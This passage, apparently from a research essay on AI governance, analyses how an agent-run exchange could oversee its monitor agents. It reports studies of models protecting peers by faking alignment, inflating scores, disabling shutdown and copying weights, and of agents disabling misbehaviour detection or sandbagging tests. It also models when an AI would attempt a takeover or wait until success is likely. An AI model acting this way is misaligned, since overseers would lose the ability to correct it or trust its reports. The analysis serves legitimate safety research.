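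For example, suppose five monitor agents each decide whether to pursue late payments. A monitor loses 1 point if it pursues them, and 5 points if it behaves differently from the other monitors, because they replace it. If the other four pursue late payments, a monitor loses 1 point by joining them and 5 by holding back. If the other four do nothing, it loses nothing by doing the same and 6 points by acting alone. Full enforcement and no enforcement are therefore both equilibria. Publishing the rule doesn't change these losses, though it may persuade each monitor that the others will enforce it. If a monitor lost 6 points by pursuing late payments, perhaps because late payers retaliate, no enforcement would be the only equilibrium, and no announcement could change that.

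Mailath and colleagues point out that almost everyone in Connecticut ignored a law against contraceptives for many years, while people in California went on applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory.

The economist Kaushik Basu develops a similar theory in *The republic of beliefs*. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, he criticises economists for assuming that police officers and judges just do their jobs, when they have aims of their own. Odorović (2020), reviewing Basu's book, objects that officers need a reason to enforce, and that it is hard to see why anyone would discipline an officer for ignoring speeders if there were no speed limit. She concludes that the law must change payoffs after all. Her example does show that some equilibria are very unlikely to arise without a written law, so the law is more useful than "ink on paper"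 suggests. But it still works by changing what officers and their superiors expect of one another.

The rulebook of an exchange run entirely by agents would be only as reliable as those expectations. A few visible failures to enforce the rules could lead all five monitors to stop enforcing them, even if the rules stayed the same, and copies of one model would probably revise their expectations together. Authority can also pass to agents that the rulebook doesn't mention. In the Hugging Face case, an agent obeyed a veto from a peer that no human had put in charge.

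The argument doesn't apply to rules that software enforces automatically. If the bank connection blocks every payment without an approval, that rule changes what the agents can do, and so can change the equilibria. It has this effect only while no agent can alter the software, and OpenAI's agents disabled parts of the system meant to detect their misbehaviour.

### Building a reliable panel from unreliable monitors

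Engineers answer the regress differently, by building reliable systems from unreliable parts. In the 1950s, John von Neumann showed that a machine can compute reliably with components that sometimes fail, by running several copies of each step and taking the majority result. This works only if the failures are rare enough and independent of one another.

The same method works for monitors. If five monitors each miss 10% of violations independently, a majority vote misses a violation only when at least three of them miss it:

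10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

This assumes that someone trustworthy counts the votes. If the monitors must decide by exchanging messages, a corrupt one can send different messages to different others. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that honest participants can be sure of agreeing despite *f* faulty ones only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 participants in all.

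Three monitors can't reliably agree on a decision if one of them lies. Suppose A tells B to suspend a seller, but C tells B that A said to clear the seller. Either A sent two different messages or C is misreporting, and B can't tell which. A fourth monitor gives B another report of what A said, so the honest monitors can all follow the same majority.

The proof assumes that messages arrive within a known time, that recipients know who sent them, and that no more than *f* participants are faulty. If monitors sign their messages so that nobody can alter them in transit, they can tolerate more liars, as long as the messages still arrive on time. An owner that can register many identities can exceed the limit of *f* faulty participants. The proof guarantees only that honest monitors agree, so if they all misread an invoice in the same way, they will agree on the wrong verdict.

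An operator has to treat as one block any monitors that can fail together. A group of ten monitors can tolerate three faulty members, so if four run on the same model, a flaw in that model is enough to break the guarantee. For the group to survive the failure of any single model, each model must run fewer than a third of the monitors, which requires at least four models.

Software should run the voting procedure, because models vary in how well they notice a liar. Anthropic gave an agent overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, without warning the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The agent could have found the liar by looking for a scout whose reports two others contradicted. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

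### Monitors that fail together

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. All five then miss the same 5% of violations, so voting can't catch them. Their other misses are independent, and a majority vote reduces those to about 0.1% of violations. The panel therefore misses about 5% of violations, six times as many as the independent panel, and would still miss 5% if it had a hundred such monitors.

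Even 5% is too optimistic if agents can adapt, because a seller that finds the blind spot can commit all its violations there, and the panel will miss nearly all of them.

Copies of one model probably share many blind spots. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same name for a branch of code, Anthropic reports that several agents in a writers' workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects had similar failures even though they could communicate. None of these agents was judging anything, and Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more. Still, using five copies with the same prompt and evidence is closer to using one judge than five independent ones.

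Using different models as monitors may help less than an operator would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The correlation was substantial and was higher among more accurate models, which an exchange would want as monitors.

This measure doesn't translate directly into an error rate for a panel. Two monitors that wrongly clear a seller always give the same wrong answer, because there are only two possible verdicts. The panel's reliability depends on how often its monitors are wrong about the same seller, which the operator would have to measure on cases from its own market.

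Anderson recommends always using a different model for the monitor than for the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. He worries that something in a shared environment, such as text in a codebase or on a common website, could make many agents misbehave at once. The exchange's monitors would all read documents written by the agents they judge, so a single delivery note with hidden instructions could reach them all.

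### Monitors that protect other agents

Monitors may also fail together because they are reluctant to have another agent shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models from six developers would protect another model although nobody had given them that goal. The models introduced errors into their responses, changed system settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to be aligned and copied model weights out of the system.

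Some of this behaviour would directly undermine an institution. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models inflated weak peers' scores to keep them above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, a model acting as critic pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were monitoring it, then altered the scores when it thought they weren't.

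*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, supports the main findings and the original result that models resist a peer's shutdown more if they have worked well with it before. But it found no significant difference in how models protected an AI agent that might be shut down and a human employee who might be fired. The behaviour may therefore be general leniency towards colleagues rather than special loyalty to other AI systems.

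If so, some precautions that institutions take with human examiners should help. The exchange can conceal from a monitor whose conduct it is judging, keep monitors from working with the agents they judge, and leave the likely penalty out of the case file. Nobody has shown that these measures would be enough. Adding monitors from more developers would not solve this problem, since every model that Potter and colleagues evaluated showed the behaviour.

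### Conventions that agents form themselves

An operator might hope to avoid the regress by letting agents develop their own norms. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether populations of language-model agents could at least settle on a convention. According to Anagnou and Salge, the experiment paired agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent picked one of ten names for an object. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a population.

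The populations reliably settled on a single name. They tended towards particular names even though individual agents had no preference, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this bias. In a follow-up, Flint and colleagues simulated larger populations that chose between two words, using choice probabilities taken from four models. Above a certain size, every population that reached a consensus settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. An operator may therefore be able to predict a large population's convention by simulating it, but would have to repeat the simulation when the models change.

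Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority could overturn a settled convention. They introduced agents that always used a rival name, and when there were enough of these agents, the rest of the population adopted that name. On the steel exchange, a firm that runs many agents could try to change a convention about how soon buyers pay in the same way.

Agreeing on names is an easy case, because agents gain by matching and have no incentive to deviate. Vallinder and Hughes studied a harder one, in which populations of twelve agents decided over twelve rounds how much to give one another. The higher-scoring half survived each generation, and new agents read their advice before writing strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running GPT-4o. When agents could give up resources to punish one another, the Claude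 agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while agents running Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

These models are old, but their age probably matters less than the difference between the two games. The operator can let agents choose a common file format or delivery time, because any shared choice will work. But if sellers have to give up profit to protect buyers, the operator can't assume that a protective norm will emerge or last.

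### Where the regress can stop

A simple program is the best final enforcer when it can do the job. Code that counts votes, holds deposits and stores logs has no incentive to protect other agents, and people can inspect it line by line. It works automatically, like Hurwicz's tyre-slashing device. But such code can't decide whether a delivery note is misleading, so a person or an AI agent still has to make judgements like that.

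The exchange could give them to a few well-tested agents. It can choose their models and prompts itself, and test five monitors far more thoroughly than a thousand purchasing agents. It still can't rule out that a monitor recognises when it is being tested, and the monitors would be an obvious target for bribes and hidden instructions. Running them on models from at least four developers would limit the damage from a flaw in one model, but not from a flaw they all share.

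Human judges are slower than agents, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the monitors. If the exchange imposes 300 penalties a week, firms appeal a tenth of them and each appeal takes two hours, a court needs 60 hours a week, which two full-time judges could cover. But firms only appeal penalties they think are wrong. A guilty seller that a monitor has cleared won't appeal, and buyers who overpaid a cartel may never find out.

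The court therefore has to look for wrongful acquittals itself, by re-examining a sample of cleared cases and planting violations. If a monitor covers up one violation in five, planting twenty gives the court a 99% chance of catching it at least once, provided the monitor can't tell them from real ones. Hurwicz describes a similar sting against an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Officials outside that chain ran the sting, which also advanced their own careers. The exchange could likewise reward its human investigators for exposing monitors that cover up violations, as long as they have to prove each case.

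People can be corrupt too, which is why Hurwicz puts voters above all the other guardians. On the exchange, the voters would be the member firms, who could dismiss the people who run the court and choose the monitors. But if sellers outnumber buyers and a simple majority decides, the sellers could keep a court that ignores cartels. Letting buyers dismiss the court on their own would solve that problem, but they could then also dismiss a court for fining buyers who pay late.

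## Would an institution hold against agents more capable than its overseers?

Member firms can dismiss a corrupt court only if nobody inside the exchange can stop them. Most of the exchange's other safeguards also work only if nobody inside can block them. A fine fails if the agent can erase the debt, and a suspension fails if the agent can restore its own access. Agents much more capable than the people running an exchange might be able to do both.

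### Law before values

The economist Robin Hanson made the optimistic case in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values*. He argues that if you had to move to another country, you would probably look for one where people value your skills, what you like is sold cheaply and you are protected from theft and violence, rather than consult surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should judge robots in the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be productive and to obey a law that both sides accept. He thinks it matters little what robots want if they get it mainly through trade.

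Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have little labour to sell. Like retirees choosing where to live on their savings, they will mostly need neighbours that respect property. Hanson hopes that robots will need a law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law will cover people.

*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains why a powerful majority might obey the law in its dealings with a weak minority. Everyone else could agree today to seize retirees' savings, but they don't. The seizure would be difficult to organise, and it would make seizing the savings of another small group easier, so members of the majority have reason to fear for themselves.

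*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI that wanted people to get what they value would, in principle, be far better than one that only traded with them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson considers the ideal of proving that AI systems, and every system they go on to create, have benign values. He thinks, however, that it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties.

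A commenter on the original post asks why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law wouldn't give them other good values. If robots keep the law because they were built to, Hanson's proposal is a kind of alignment. The law can restrain agents with unknown aims only if obeying it is in their interest.

### Why an agent might prefer trade to war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model that interest as a game. They consider AI systems that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and could do great harm but could still lose a fight. Under current law, such a system belongs to its developer, which has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has good reason to prevent that. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The AI's payoff is listed first.

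| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AI with penalties adds nothing, because it already expects humans to switch it off.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help. Humans could still exploit an AI that obeyed them, but the AI would get 1,500 instead of 0 and humans would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI would then rather obey than fight, and humans would rather exploit it than ignore it. But this result is fragile, because no transfer would work if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Giving the AI more than 1,000 would then leave humans with less than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

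Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time and go to court if the other side didn't deliver. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely, while an attack happens once. If each trade earns each side 3 points, both have more than 5,000 points after 1,667 trades.

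That figure ignores discounting, and with enough discounting no number of trades is sufficient, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each round is worth *δ* times the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an agent would have to value a euro next year at about 80 cents or more today. The risk of being switched off counts as discounting too. With the model's numbers, a perfectly patient agent that saw a 0.1% chance each day of losing everything would value endless trade at only about 3,000, and would do better to attack if it expected humans not to.

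Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, peace isn't guaranteed. Mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights before AIs are dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to cooperate.

### The price of a failed coup

An agent that breaks an ordinary norm may have to pay for it afterwards. One that overturns the institution escapes punishment, because nobody is left to impose it. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* what the agent gains if it does, and *S* what the agent loses if it fails. On average, the attempt is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*S*, so the institution deters it if

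*qG* ≤ (1 − *q*)*S*

With *S* at 100, the condition gives these limits:

| Chance of success | Largest prize the penalty deters an agent from seeking |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 11 |

At a 90% chance of success, the penalty would have to be nine times the prize to deter an agent, but the exchange can take only what the agent has. These figures also hold only if the exchange discovers every failed attempt. If it discovers one in ten, the penalty deters an agent with a 1% chance of success only from prizes up to 990, and an undiscovered agent can try again.

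Under this condition, giving AIs property can make them either safer or more dangerous. An agent that expects to be deleted next week has almost nothing to lose, so even a tiny chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Savings and contracts increase *S*, but an agent can also spend its savings on becoming more powerful, which raises *q*. If its wealth raises *S* from 100 to 1,000 and *q* from 1% to 20%, the largest prize it can be trusted not to try to take falls from 9,900 to 4,000.

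For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. They might have to disclose how they use their computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much closer it brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if the AI had not yet done any harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs broad privacy rights and the right to copy themselves freely. They add that a shutdown system could deter an attack even if it worked only sometimes.

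A patient agent can defeat this arrangement if its overseers don't notice its power growing. With a prize of 5,000 and a penalty of 100, it does better by complying while its chance of success is below about 2%. If it expects that chance to reach 50% next year, it can wait, and until then its record will look like that of an agent that would never try.

### How large a gap can law survive?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that rules of mutual restraint suit people partly because people are roughly equal in power. Nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else for long, since even the strongest person has to sleep. A group of AI agents can run day and night, so the need for sleep doesn't protect people from them.

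Still, the two sides don't have to be exactly equal in power. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from war and prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning were 90%, it would expect 72% from war and humans would expect 8%. Peace would then be possible only if the AI got at least 72%. Law could survive a large gap in power, but property rights that gave the AI much less than it could win by force probably couldn't.

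Trade makes peace more attractive as long as people have something to sell, which they may even if AIs are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour but charges $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers because doing the work itself would tie up chips. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, it does better by taking their energy. Peace may therefore depend as much on which resource is scarce as on how capable the AI is.

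The argument fails completely if an AI is powerful enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights make no difference, and "we are dead either way," if an AI can defeat humans with almost no losses and has nothing to gain from trade.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* examines when a much stronger AI would take people's property. At first glance, it would do so if the property's value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded that of anything the owner might produce with it. Its author had expected law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are, but came to think somewhat better of Hanson's idea. In Hanson's later era, people are retirees who produce little, so their protection would depend almost entirely on seizure being costly.

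Hanson's argument relies on agents fearing that they will be the next victim, which requires many independent agents. Another commenter on his post worries that AI will instead concentrate power in a single system, and argues that any workable law must prevent that. Millions of copies of one model could have the same effect. Salib and Goldstein themselves note that copies would act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Such a group would contain no minority with reason to fear being next.

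### Whose law would it be?

Even if there were many independent agents, they might keep a law that protects only themselves. Human law already protects people and companies from one another but treats AI systems as property. Salib and Goldstein point out that the industrial mistreatment of animals is legal and common, and this doesn't seem to have made anyone's savings less safe. When the line between two groups is this clear, harming one sets little precedent for harming the other, so agents could strictly enforce contracts among themselves and still take people's homes.

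People may gradually hand control of the rules to more capable agents, which might then not have to seize it. An exchange that lets agents read its logs, judge breaches and draft new norms may eventually have nobody who understands its rulebook well enough to object. According to Trivedi and colleagues, AI systems can change their policies in days, while people and institutions take weeks to years to adapt. Even if people keep the formal right to amend the rules, their amendments could always be designed for earlier versions of the agents.

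Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights such as voting. They observe that foreign companies keep their property without a vote because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trading with them. People living under rules written by agents would have the same protection, but only while the agents benefited from trading with them.

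Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines the case where people deliberately give a superintelligent AI binding authority over a limited area. Countries already delegate power to experts, such as central bankers. This works because legislatures can follow what a central bank does, judge its record and take the power back. Rost argues that theories of government tacitly assume that those who delegate power and those who receive it have a roughly equal ability to understand.

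Rost tests the AI authority on six requirements, which are legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. It fails four of them for structural reasons. Better design might fix the failures on scope and resilience, but Rost argues that the other two call for new political theory. Citizens can't assess reasons they can't understand or effectively contest the decisions of an authority that is permanently far more capable than they are. Some of the checks also stop being independent, because they all rely on people's ability to oversee the AI. If the AI can mislead a court, an audit and a legislature in the same way, they don't provide three separate layers of protection.

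This is a conceptual argument about a hypothetical system, and it sets a stricter standard than safety. Under the definition of domination Rost uses, even a perfectly benevolent AI dominates people who have no effective control over it, so failing the standard doesn't show that the AI would hurt anyone. The loss of independence between checks is the more worrying result for safety.

### Norms that people keep without a threat

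Human institutions also survive because many people don't calculate whether to overthrow them. Hart distinguished people who see a rule only as a sign of when they will be punished from people who take an internal point of view. The second group treat the rule as a standard for their own conduct and a reason to criticise others who break it.

The psychologist Tom Tyler found evidence of this in interviews with Chicago residents, reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). People's moral views and their belief that the authorities were legitimate predicted whether they obeyed the law better than their estimates of the risk of punishment did. They saw authorities as more legitimate if they thought the procedures were fair. These results suggest that sanctions alone don't explain why people comply. But the study relied on self-reports and mostly covered everyday offences, such as speeding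 and littering, so we can't infer from it how many people would resist a coup.

Hart thought that only a legal system's officials have to take the internal point of view, by accepting the rules as common standards for their own work. The system still works if ordinary citizens obey out of fear. Purchasing agents on the exchange could therefore comply only to avoid fines, as long as the judges, monitors and administrators accepted the rules as common standards.

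Officials who may refuse to cooperate make a coup less likely to succeed, and much of this protection comes from different people refusing for their own reasons. Suppose an agent can take over the exchange only if ten officials all cooperate, and each has a 50% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the takeover succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and a penalty of 100 for failure deters attempts on prizes up to about 102,000. If the ten are copies of one model that always decide alike, the takeover succeeds half the time, and the same penalty deters attempts only on prizes up to 100.

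AI agents might be able to internalise norms too. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to train AIs to be internally motivated to obey the law. Most models in the toner experiment obeyed a firm rule even though there was no penalty for breaking it, which is consistent with such a motive. But nobody knows how any of them would act if they had a good chance of taking control.

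*Alignment as equilibrium design* treats alignment as a problem of incentives and correction, drawing on economics instead of moral philosophy. A commenter on the paper points out that wanting good behaviour "even when we can't check it" raises the question of the agent's "moral character". A successful coup is the extreme case, because afterwards nobody can check or correct the agents. Trivedi and colleagues add that institutions last only while participants accept them as legitimate, and that participants who don't will resist, evade the rules or leave. It isn't clear what would make an institution legitimate to an AI agent, or whether fair procedures would affect agents as they affected people in Chicago.

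### Incentives when nobody knows the agents' aims or abilities

If officials' motives can't be verified either, the remaining option is to design incentives that work whatever the motives are. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory of such incentives. The designer knows neither what an agent wants nor what it can do, and commits to a schedule of rewards or permissions that depends on what the agent reports about itself. Under that schedule, the agent must do best by reporting honestly and then acting as instructed. Tests help because an agent can't demonstrate an ability it lacks, although it can hide one it has.

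In the simplest examples, the right action is a number *θ*, and the designer loses (*a* − *θ*)² if the agent chooses *a*. An agent with bias *b* prefers *θ* + *b*. For example, a purchasing agent with a bias of 5 would order 45 tonnes of steel when the firm needs 40.

One result concerns agents that can fail tests on purpose. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can do as well as if it knew every agent's ability and bias. Passing a hard test then indicates a small bias, so the designer can safely give wider permissions to agents that pass. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them more, but they can pretend to be weak, so the best it can do is give every agent the same permissions. Asking or testing the agents doesn't help. An overseer with highly capable agents has most reason to fear this second case.

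Other results are more hopeful. If agents have different beliefs about one another, and rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit, the designer can bring about any outcome by scoring agents on their reports about their peers. In the simple model, a weak monitor can also control a stronger agent, even though the monitor doesn't know the right action and may be biased. The designer can offer the monitor a menu of reward schedules, and the monitor will always pick one that makes the stronger agent choose correctly.

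These results depend on conditions that a capable agent might remove. The weak monitor has to observe the stronger agent's bias, for instance by reading its reasoning, but AISI has found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. The rewards also have to matter to the agent, and it must not be able to take them without earning them.

The framework is also static. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to agents that act repeatedly and whose reports and actions change the rules they face later. The designer can use this to reward good conduct with more freedom, but that also gives an agent planning a takeover a reason to behave well until it has enough freedom to succeed.
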